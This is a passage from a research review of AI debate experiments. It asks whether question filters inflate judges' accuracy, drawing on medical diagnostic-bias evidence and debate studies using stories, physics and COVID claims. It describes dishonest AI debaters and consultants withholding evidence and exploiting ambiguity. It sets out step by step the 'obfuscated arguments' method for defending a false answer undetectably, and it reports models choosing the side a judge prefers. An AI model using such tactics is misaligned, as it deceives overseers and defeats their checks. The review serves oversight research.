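Usher-Smith and colleagues also simulated the mechanism. They gave each simulated person a true value of a trait such as blood glucose, and defined disease as a value above a threshold. The test measured the trait imperfectly, so it mostly misclassified people close to the threshold. When one in five people had the disease and many of them were near the threshold, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 95%. When the population instead formed two well-separated groups, with the same share diseased, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%. A clarity filter has much the same effect on a set of questions, since it removes those near the boundary between "true" and "false".

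Researchers can create such a separation without intending to. In a case–control study, they recruit people known to have a disease and, separately, people known not to have it. Their disease status is often "more clear-cut than it is in clinical practice", according to *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text from the University of California, San Francisco.

Researchers usually measure the consequences by comparing many published studies by their diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* (Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues, 2024) cites two such reviews, by Lijmer and colleagues (1999) and Rutjes and colleagues (2006). Among the 218 test evaluations in the 1999 review, those that compared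 diseased patients with a separate control group had odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those that used an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). For a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both truly 80%, a threefold increase would make both appear to be about 87%.

Rutjes and colleagues analyzed 487 studies and estimated that comparing severe cases with healthy controls multiplied the odds ratio by 4.9. Only five of the studies had this design, so the interval was wide (0.6 to 37) and the estimate is weak evidence by itself. A clarity filter is closer to a milder kind of selection they examined, in which studies did not enroll every eligible patient in turn. Those studies had odds ratios 1.5 times as high (1.0 to 2.1), perhaps because the researchers left out complicated cases. An increase of that size would raise a true accuracy of 80% to an apparent 83%.

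Selection can also lower apparent accuracy. In the 2006 review, studies that selected patients by referral for the test rather than by symptoms had odds ratios half as high (0.3 to 0.9). Rutjes and colleagues suggest that patients who almost certainly have the disease skip the test, while those who almost certainly don't are never sent for it. This would remove the obvious cases of both kinds, as a difficulty filter does.

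Applying any of these numbers to oversight experiments would be a mistake. In Boschetti and colleagues' analysis of tests for blood clots, laboratory studies with doubtful patient selection reported sensitivity 7.6 points lower and specificity 16.3 points higher than the others. Across all types of test, after adjusting for other features of the studies, they found no clear effect of patient selection on the odds ratio. The medical evidence supports the mechanism and suggests that the size and direction of its effect vary with how researchers choose their cases. The evidence also comes from diseases that an examination can confirm. An angiogram can show whether an artery is narrowed even if cardiologists disagree, but many disputed questions have no comparable test.

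### Verification bias

Verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983, arises when selection depends on the test result itself, rather than on how clear a case is, as in spectrum bias. Doctors are more willing to order an invasive follow-up for a patient whose first test was positive, so a researcher who counts only patients with a confirmed diagnosis will include too many who tested positive.

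*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) works through a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Doctors verify the disease status of everyone who tests positive, but of only one in ten who test negative. Among the people verified, sensitivity appears to be 98% and specificity 47%. The share of people classified correctly, the closest counterpart to judge accuracy, falls from 89% to 64%, so the selection makes this test look worse overall.

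Leaving out patients without a confirmed diagnosis appears to have raised the measured accuracy of a heart test in one study. In that study, 487 patients with chest pain had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under exertion, but only 78 had the follow-up that established whether their arteries were narrowed. Among those 78, sensitivity was 74.1% and specificity was 65.0%. Alonzo applies Begg and Greenes' correction, which uses the confirmed patients to estimate the diagnoses of the others with the same test result, and gets a sensitivity of 24.0% and a specificity of 94.4%. The overall share of patients classified correctly, calculated from his figures, drops from 72% to 53%. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same result, those who had the follow-up were no sicker than those who did not. If doctors chose patients for the follow-up because they looked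 unwell, the corrected figures are wrong too.

The same problem would arise in a sandwiching experiment if researchers re-examined a question only when the judge disagreed with the answer key. Suppose 20% of the questions are ambiguous and the judge matches the key on half of those by luck. A team that reviews only the mismatches will discard the ambiguous questions the judge missed and keep the ones it matched. If the judge is right on 90% of the other questions, its measured accuracy will be 91%. The team can avoid this small increase by reviewing questions without knowing the judge's answers.

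In most clarity filters, however, experts vet the questions before any judge sees them. The effect on measured accuracy then depends on whether hard-to-verify questions are also hard to judge. The team cannot learn this from Begg and Greenes' correction unless it has recorded something about each question that accounts for both kinds of difficulty.

### Accuracy and agreement in language data

Language researchers have collected many labels per item to measure accuracy on items that divide people. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset of 4,645 examples with 100 labels each. In most of the examples, a person reads a short description and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In the others, the person chooses which of two events better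 explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

Nie and colleagues grouped the examples by how evenly each example's 100 labels were spread, and scored language models against the majority label. Models of the time, such as BERT, were about 90% accurate on the examples with the most agreement and about 50% accurate on those with the least. If accuracy declined evenly in between, keeping only the half with the most agreement would raise a model's score from 70% to 80%.

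Part of this fall comes from the labels. One example describes a person gliding with a huge parachute and asks whether the person is "falling to safety". The 100 people split evenly between "correct" and "neither", so nobody could do better than chance at predicting the majority. But when Nie and colleagues asked a new group of 100 people to label a sample from each source, the new majority matched the old one on 86% to 97% of the examples, depending on the source. The best models matched it on 64% to 85%. So people as a group had a reasonably firm view of many examples that the models got wrong.

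The dataset also provides a good argument for filtering, because an answer key that rests on a three-to-two vote is often wrong. For two of the three sources, Nie and colleagues chose examples on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. With 100 new labels per example, the majority changed in 25% of the examples from one source and 32% from the other. In one example, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the five original annotators thought it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators disagreed.

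The models tested on ChaosNLI are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Nakamura and colleagues took 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies and had 13 language models, released between 2024 and 2026, classify them under the same written rules as three doctoral students. For each text, they set one student's label aside and called the text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. In the seven studies with more reliable coding, the models matched the set-aside label on about 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. With a gap of 23 points, a filter that discarded the ambiguous items would inflate the score by 9 points if those items made up 40% of the set.

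The design probably understates the gap. When three students split two to one over a yes-or-no label, setting aside the dissenter leaves two who agree, so the text counts as clear even though the model is scored against the dissenter's label. Comparing texts on which all three students agreed with texts on which they split would show a larger difference.

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 lay participants, who resemble the overseers in a sandwiching experiment more than the students do. Two randomly chosen participants were 10 percentage points more likely to disagree about a text that had divided the students than about one that had not. Lay people therefore have trouble with many of the same items as people with training, as expected from the argument about decisive evidence. Some of that trouble comes from the instructions. After the researchers rewrote one study's vague coding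 rules, Krippendorff's alpha for the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Filtering before the rewrite would have discarded texts that were hard to code only because the question was poorly worded.

When people who know the material agree on an answer, others do not always find the question easy. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compares models with human coders on six features of rituals, such as whether people sing or dance in time with one another. Models did better on features that the coders agreed about, with a correlation of 0.61, but six features are too few to establish how strong the relationship is. The human coders agreed almost perfectly about synchronous singing (0.92), while the models agreed with one another at only 0.27 on a similar scale.

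How many items a unanimity rule would remove depends on the material. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) asked five people to judge whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. All five agreed on 43% of them, so requiring unanimity would discard more than half. The researchers had deliberately included many tweets they expected to be difficult, so a random sample would lose fewer. But they had also removed careless annotators, and when they read the most divisive tweets they found rhetorical questions, missing context and anger with no clear target. They concluded that most of the disagreement was genuine and called for more ambiguous cases in test sets.

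### How a debate could change the gap

The classifiers and medical tests in these studies work alone, but a judge in a sandwiching experiment has help, which may improve accuracy more on some questions than on others. A capable honest debater might find a decisive fact that the experts overlooked, allowing the judge to settle a contestable question. In the worked example, if debate raised the judge's accuracy on contestable questions from 65% to 80%, the three-expert rule would inflate the score by only 2 points.

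Contestable questions also make the dishonest debater's job easier. This debater can support the wrong answer by quoting real specialists and studies, whereas a clear question requires hiding or distorting the fact that decides it. The judge may then have no way to tell which side has the better case. If the judge could only guess on contestable questions, the same rule would inflate the score by 9 points.

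## What do debates about short stories show?

In three sets of experiments, people judged debates about QuALITY stories. Debate did not help the judges in the first set. In the other two, judges of the best debates were right 84% and 88% of the time, about ten percentage points higher than in consultancy. The experiments differ in what the judges could read, who debated and how strictly the researchers filtered the questions, so filtering is only one possible reason for the different results.

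### Judges who could open the story

In the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, 14 professional writers read the stories and wrote a short argument for each of two answers, one correct and one wrong but tempting. Each argument came with up to three excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the excerpts, and the story with both the excerpts and the arguments.

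The excerpts helped the judges, but adding the arguments did not. On about half of the questions, both hurried readers and people who knew the whole story had found the wrong answer tempting. Judges answered these questions correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with both the excerpts and the arguments.

The two arguments in this experiment did not respond to each other, although debate is supposed to work through rebuttal. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also used better judges, the 16 most accurate of 32 in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement and the option to abstain. With the arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%.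 With only the story and excerpts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers changed the payments to reward caution, judges abstained more often. Under both payment schemes, none of the gaps between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

### Judges who saw only quotations

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, who could read only what the debaters wrote and the passages they chose to quote. Software verified that each quotation was verbatim. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team, and they took turns as debaters and judges. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. Their accuracy was 84% in 154 debates and 74% in 96 consultancies, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). An average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed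 3.5% of the story, or about 1,000 characters.

One debate question concerns the story "The Cool War", in which a Soviet agent named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans (the correct answer) or wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States", which appears to support the wrong answer. But the honest debater quoted a later scene in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and then a report of their arrest. The judge finished 99% confident in the correct answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant argued for the wrong answer and kept returning to the line about a disturbance. The consultant never mentioned that Pashkov had planted the invoice, even when the judge asked for evidence on the other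 side. That judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

Khan and colleagues also hid the story, but their debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. For every turn, the model wrote 16 arguments, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, and software again checked the quotations. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgements about 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% of the time in consultancies. People who saw neither the story nor any arguments were right 60% of the time, but they answered a separate set of 24 questions, so debate's 28-point improvement over that baseline is approximate.

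The team also filtered its judges, keeping 21 of the original 30 based partly on their agreement with one another and partly on the quality of their explanations. The 88% is therefore an estimate for careful judges, and less careful ones might do worse.

| Experiment | Who debated | What the judge could read | Correct with debate | Correct in the comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Writers | Story for 90 seconds, excerpts | 71.7% | 73.3% (no arguments) |
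| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Writers | Story for up to 5 minutes, excerpts | 72.2% | 74.8% (no arguments) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations only | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 78% | 80% (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 88% | 78% (consultancy) |

The one-turn figures cover the half of the questions described above. In the two-turn experiment, judges abstained on 7% to 8% of the questions, which lowers both figures.

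### Why hiding the story matters

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why debate helped their judges but not earlier judges. Their debates could always continue for another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure. Their judges could ask questions. And the judges couldn't see the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. Khan and colleagues' later results count against the first two reasons, since their debates had a fixed length and their judges did equally well whether or not they could ask questions. The hidden story is therefore the most likely of the three reasons.

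In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) similarly infer from earlier studies that some of debate's benefit on QuALITY comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check an argument. They note that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the passage.

Several other results fit this explanation. In the one-turn experiment, the excerpts produced all the improvement. Khan and colleagues ran debates for a language-model judge with quotations alone, arguments alone, and both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater who doesn't have to quote can lie more easily. When the team surveyed its human judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations.

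In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated the effect of seeing both sides from the effect of rebuttal. Their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on human judgements, was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant and 77% after a debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants side by side, each arguing for a different answer without seeing the other's case. Rebuttal therefore added at most two points of the nine-point gain from debate.

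Debate can also help when nothing is hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues showed the judge whole programming problems and logic puzzles with proposed answers, and adding a critic made the judge more accurate in three of five pairings of models. But in the QuALITY experiments, most of the benefit seems to come from showing the judge the right passages.

If debate works by delivering decisive quotations, the choice of questions matters more, because debate should work best on questions that a few quotations can decide, and a clarity filter tends to keep those questions. Michael and colleagues also note that a debater may not be able to convey an expert's intuition, or a pattern learned from many examples, by showing a judge a few passages.

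### Unclear questions that passed the filters

Some doubtful questions remained in these experiments despite the filtering. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debaters rated 10% of the marked answers as fully arguable and another 3% as probably or definitely wrong. The team used these ratings to estimate the highest score a judge could expect. They gave half credit for an arguable answer and none for a wrong one, and arrived at about 92.5%. The judges scored 8.5 points below that estimate and 16 points below 100%.

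The ratings also allow a rough estimate of judges' accuracy on the clear questions. If judges could only guess on the arguable 10% and always missed the 3% with a wrong key, they must have answered about 91% of the other questions correctly to reach 84% overall. If they did equally well on every kind of question, their accuracy on the clear ones was also 84%. The doubtful questions could therefore have lowered the score by anywhere from zero to seven points. The researchers note that the ceiling may be above 92.5%, since debaters could sometimes guess which answer the question's writer had intended even when they disagreed with it.

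In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues read four stories and the arguments about them, and noticed two broad classes of question. In one class, one answer was clearly right and the other false, and writers arguing for the right answer could point to the facts. The other class required interpretation, such as identifying a story's mood. Both answers could be correct, although one was better or more complete, and the two sides' arguments seemed more evenly matched. The researchers suspected that these questions made debate about reading comprehension especially difficult, but they did not compare judges' accuracy on the two classes to check.

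Those interpretive questions had already passed a clarity filter. A reader who thinks one answer is slightly better can choose it and honestly call the question clear. If most readers have the same slight preference, a vote won't show how close the question was. Requiring unanimity would remove some of these questions, but would keep any on which every reader leaned the same way.

The one-turn experiment allows a rough check on whether arguments do more harm when the wrong answer is defensible, because Parrish and colleagues reported accuracy separately according to who had found the wrong answer tempting. Adding arguments to the excerpts lowered accuracy by 2.8 points when the wrong answer had tempted only hurried readers, and by 4.6 points when it had tempted only people who knew the whole story. The second group probably contains more arguable questions, so its larger drop is expected.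 However, the drop was only 1.6 points when the wrong answer had tempted both kinds of reader, which doesn't fit the pattern. The researchers concluded that better arguments for the wrong answers were unlikely to explain the lower accuracy in the second group, because judges who saw only the story also did worse on those questions.

### What counts as true when a question is ambiguous

On ambiguous QuALITY questions, a high score partly reflects skill at guessing what the test writer was thinking. A real person's question has no marked answer to guess. If someone asks whether a flat is "close to the centre", the debaters need to know whether that person plans to walk or drive. Michael and colleagues say debaters could learn this from information about the person, by inferring it from cues, or by asking. They suggest that debaters might need to do so before committing to an answer, which the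 QuALITY protocol does not allow because it assigns the answers at the start.

They also see a danger in letting debaters help settle the meaning of a question. A debater could talk the judge into a reading that favours the debater's answer but works against the judge's interests. For example, a renter without a car might come to accept "ten minutes by car" as the meaning of "close". A test that contains only questions with one accepted reading can't show whether judges would resist this kind of persuasion.

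### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Both teams that hid the story read the debates and consultancies that judges got wrong and labelled the causes, sometimes giving a single mistake several labels. The table lists the labels that concern unclear questions or evidence, and the most common other causes. The approximate number of mistakes is calculated from the percentages.

| Cause | Debates, Michael and colleagues (about 24 mistakes) | Consultancies, Michael and colleagues (about 25) | Debates, Khan and colleagues (about 57) | Consultancies, Khan and colleagues (about 104) |
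|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad question: false premise or plainly wrong key | 13% | 4% | No such label | No such label |
| Question turns on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% | No such label | No such label |
| Correct answer is only implicit in the story | 4% | 8% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answer is hard to show with quotations | No such label | No such label | 26% | 5% |
| Honest side used its evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
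| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Does not apply | 52% | Does not apply | 74% |

In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, between 26% and 40% of the mistakes involved an answer that was implicit or hard to show with quotations, depending on how much the two labels overlap. Every untimed reader had chosen the marked answer to these questions and called them clear. These mistakes are therefore consistent with the idea that judges do worse when no short passage settles the question, even if people who have read the whole story agree on the answer. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, between 13% and 25% of the mistakes had at least one of the three labels for unclear questions and implicit answers.

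These percentages can't establish how much harder such questions are, because neither team labelled the judgements that were correct. Suppose, for illustration, that each question is either easy or hard to settle with quotations, and that 26% of the mistakes fall on the hard ones. With an overall error rate of 12%, the meaning of that 26% depends on how common hard questions are:

- If they make up 10% of all questions, judges are wrong on 31% of them and on 10% of the others.
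- If they make up 26%, judges are wrong on 12% of both kinds.
- If they make up 40%, judges are wrong on 8% of them and on 15% of the others.

The same 26% is therefore compatible with hard-to-quote answers being three times as risky as other answers, or only half as risky.

The numbers are also small. In the study by Michael and colleagues, three mistakes account for the "bad question" share, two for slight differences in meaning and one for implicit answers. Khan and colleagues have more mistakes, but these come from just 47 questions, each of which received about ten debate judgements. About 15 mistakes are labelled "hard to show", and two especially difficult questions could have produced all of them.

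The labels are hard to tell apart because, when a debater fails to find a convincing quotation, a reader has to decide whether the debater overlooked a good passage or the story contains none. Khan and colleagues attribute two-thirds of mistakes to poor use of evidence, but in some of these the evidence itself may have been weak. The difficulty of labelling may also explain why the share of "hard to show" labels is higher in debates than in consultancies. When a consultant argues for the wrong answer, nobody tries to show the judge evidence for the right one, so a reader has less reason to notice that doing so would have been difficult.

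Khan and colleagues also pooled up to six judgements on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, and accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The pooled judgements were therefore wrong on only one or two of the 47 questions, and most individual mistakes were on questions that the group got right. Pooling would not have helped this much if many debates had left every judge guessing. The team had evidently succeeded in selecting questions that most judges could answer with help, so its results give little information about questions on which a debate leaves every judge unsure.

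### Do the filters explain the success?

Filtering questions is not enough to guarantee that debate will help. Debate failed in the first experiments, even though those questions also came from QuALITY and Parrish and colleagues used QuALITY's data to remove some ambiguous ones. This reduced the average number of questions per story from the 14.2 for which writers had prepared arguments to 13.3.

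But this filter was milder than the later ones. It removed about 6% of the questions for which writers had prepared arguments, while the later teams also required every untimed reader to have chosen the answer in the key. The experiments that succeeded therefore differed from those that failed in two ways, because they used a stricter filter and also hid the story. We can't tell from these experiments alone how much each change contributed.

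The experiment by Arnesen and colleagues helps to separate the effect of hiding the story from the effect of filtering the questions, because it hid the story but used a milder filter. They used 433 questions from QuALITY's HARD subset, and the only exclusions they describe were to avoid overlap with their training data. Debate still beat single consultancy by nine points, close to the ten-point advantage in the two experiments with strict filters. This suggests that hiding the story matters more to debate's advantage than requiring readers to be unanimous. The comparison is imperfect because the judge was a trained model rather than a person.

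The GPT-4 debates run by Michael and colleagues are further evidence that filtering questions is not enough to make debate help a judge. Debaters also have to be good at finding evidence. The GPT-4 debates used the same strict filter and hidden story as the human debates, but judges were right slightly less often than in consultancy (78% against 80%). The model quoted much less than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

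None of these comparisons shows whether filtering inflated the accuracy figures. In the first experiments, debate did not improve on a baseline without arguments that used the same questions. If the filter made those questions easier to judge, it could have raised both scores equally, and the difference would still be zero. Likewise, the ten-point advantage in the later experiments could be correct even if 84% and 88% are too high for the questions the filter removed.

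Measuring the inflation would require running the same kind of debate, with the same kind of judges, on both the questions the filters kept and the ones they discarded. A brief search found no study that did this, and none that reanalyzed the published debates by how ambiguous each question was.

The existing data could support a partial test. Thirteen per cent of the human debates run by Michael and colleagues is about 20, so an estimate of accuracy on the doubtful questions would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues is much larger. They released the arguments and judgements for 1,472 questions, and QuALITY includes the untimed readers' verdicts on whether each question was clear. If at least one reader objected to one in ten of those questions, about 150 could be compared with the rest, each with three judgements per condition.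 But the judges in that experiment could open the story, so the comparison would give only indirect evidence about debates in which judges cannot.

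## What happens when debates move to harder or contested questions?

Human judges were less accurate when researchers moved debate away from short stories. After a debate, judges were right about 70% of the time on COVID-19 claims and 58% of the time on recent technology, compared with 84% and 88% on stories. The researchers chose these newer questions for having verifiable answers too, so openness to dispute may not explain the drop. The first debates on harder material had already shown that questions with clear answers can be very hard to judge.

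### Arguments too long to check

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates on short problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In *Writeup*, a 2020 post about the project, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say they had also tried debates about a text the judge couldn't see. They chose physics partly because its concepts would be unfamiliar and confusing to the judge.

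The team's clarity filter required that anyone who understood a problem should see that one answer was clearly right. They also wanted problems with no simple, knock-down argument for that answer, so that the judge would have to combine several lines of reasoning. This second criterion rules out questions that a single quotation can settle. The first was hard to meet. Several promising problems turned out to be underspecified, which the team noticed only when they tried to argue for the wrong answer and found that they had a reasonable case.

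The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes. Early free-form debates fell short, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. One cause was ambiguity in the arguments, which can persist even when the question is clear. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, one debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice does sink lower, but the ice and air together don't displace more water. The debater could use "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and air together, depending on which step the opponent attacked. To address this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who doesn't know which meaning will later be convenient.

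Cross-examination did not solve a second problem, which Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build an argument that must contain an error somewhere, although neither side knows where. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. The debater has to defend a false answer, F. They choose a related claim, A, that is about 50% likely to be true as far as either debater can tell.
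2. They assert two things: that A is true, and that if A is true, F follows. Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition never holds.
3. The honest debater knows that F is false but not whether A is true, so they can't say which assertion to reject.
4. The dishonest debater defends each assertion in the same way, using new claims that neither side can settle. There are now four assertions, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one.

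After five rounds there are 32 assertions, only one of which is false, so a judge who checks one at random has a 97% chance of finding nothing wrong. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions.

The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, since honest ones may be just as long. Almost every step in an obfuscated argument is right, as every step in an honest one is, and in both cases the opponent can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest physics arguments, they found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect. They constructed obfuscated arguments for every physics problem they had been studying, but they give no figures for judge accuracy and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

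A clarity filter does not protect against such arguments. Physicists may all agree on an answer because they have learned from long experience how to approach the problem, even though the only argument a lay person could follow has hundreds of steps. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to a lay person in a reasonable time.

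Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates about short stories. They point out that their debaters could quote evidence and their judges could ask questions, whereas the physics team had looked for tricky questions to find the limits of debate. A short story also gives a dishonest debater less room to mislead, because a false claim about the plot usually conflicts with some passage, and the opponent can search the whole text for it.

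### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended debate to a wider range of tasks, with language models as both debaters and judges. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have long since overtaken. The nine tasks were of three types:

- In three extractive tasks, including QuALITY, debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see.
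- In five closed tasks, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters.
- One multimodal task used college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy across the tasks. But consultancy is meant as a worst case. A more demanding test is whether the judge does better with a debate than when answering alone. When the text was hidden, every judge except the weakest did. On the closed tasks, the results depended on the judge:

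| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

These tasks were more varied than short stories but no more contested. Every question had an answer key, and the team left out the business ethics part of MMLU because its answers were not clearly right or wrong.

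Ambiguity still caused mistakes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt models into repeating common falsehoods. Kenton and colleagues read 12 TruthfulQA debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited the wrong answer. Of the 12 failures they read on artificial logic puzzles, 11 came from the judge's own faulty reasoning. These cases show how a dishonest debater can exploit ambiguous questions, but like the error counts for short stories, they don't show how often such questions mislead a judge.

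Another comparison by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the questions. In open consultancy, where the consultant defends the answer it chose, judges caught wrong answers less often than in ordinary consultancy. The researchers suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. The model chose correctly on 88% of the extractive questions and 84% of the closed ones. Its mistakes are therefore a small share of any test and barely affect overall accuracy, but in practice they are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

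### Claims that people dispute

People may argue about a question in public even though specialists agree on the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used such questions, taking claims about COVID-19 from a dataset in which experts had checked each claim against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

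Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, screen the claims for six properties, several of which come from Irving and Askell's list. These included a plausible false version, realism, and verifiability with reliable sources. They also excluded claims whose truth depended heavily on the date, then selected by hand from those that remained, which left 121 claims. They applied the realism requirement that the QuALITY and GPQA filters lack, but they also kept a clarity filter. A claim on which virologists were still divided would probably have failed the clarity filter, and the rule about dates would tend to remove claims on which scientific opinion was changing.

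The judges were 68 people recruited online, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a judge decided whether a claim was true or false, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then decided again. The models had reference sources to cite. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

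| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped each group by seven points. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge kept it only 49% of the time. Among judges with mainstream views, 23% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates.

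Other questions have no agreed answer even among specialists. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had models debate moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Without an answer key they could not calculate judge accuracy, so they measured other things:

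- **Which side a model chooses.** The researchers told the model about a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own view. Models tended to pick the side the judge would like.
- **Which side wins.** Models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had held beforehand.
- **Whether speaking order matters.** When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage.
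- **How good the arguments are.** A separate model compared arguments in pairs and rated those that went against the debater's own view more highly.

The second speaker's advantage is useful to know about because it is a flaw whichever answer is right. The other results are harder to interpret. Debate favoured the models' sincere views, which helps the judge only if those views are sound. This finding also suggests another explanation for Kenton and colleagues' consultancy result. Judges may miss a model's own mistakes partly because the model argues better for what it believes, and not only because those questions are harder.

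Even this study filtered its questions. The researchers started with 300 and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer when they reworded the question, which left 145. Models probably change their answers most often on the most evenly balanced dilemmas, so this rule may have removed many of them.

### Unfamiliar facts with documented answers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, returned to questions with known answers. They explain that the topics people hold the strongest beliefs about, such as politically polarized ones, often have no objective answer. So they chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, including mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and exascale computers. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false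 statement in each pair. One pair consisted of the claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the claim that it supported research into them and then lost interest.

Judges recruited online each chose one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater spoke three times, in at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 judges) to 57.6% (53 of 92), with p = 0.028 and a margin of error of about 10 points on the final figure. In consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate judges' starting accuracy was low partly because the experimenters had arranged for about half of them to hold a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never worked.

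Judges' confidence partly predicted their accuracy. In a larger pool that included judges from a group experiment, 61% of the judgements made after a debate were correct. Among the most confident 28% of judgements, 75% were correct, which is still below the average for short stories. The best method of combining judges' answers, a vote weighted by their confidence, was correct 65% of the time.

Faulty answer keys can't explain such low scores. The researchers wrote the statements, and no domain expert checked them. Some are imprecise, such as the one about the American ban on civil supersonic flight, which doesn't mention that the ban applied only over land. But wrong keys barely change a score that is already close to 50%. Even if one key in five were wrong, a measured accuracy of 57.6% would mean a true accuracy of only about 63%, by the earlier formula for label noise.

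These questions are also uncontested. Carro and colleagues call their task structurally simple because it needs specialist knowledge but few steps of reasoning. Most of the statements are facts that a reader could look up in a few minutes. Judges who couldn't look them up were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate.

### When debate helps a weaker model

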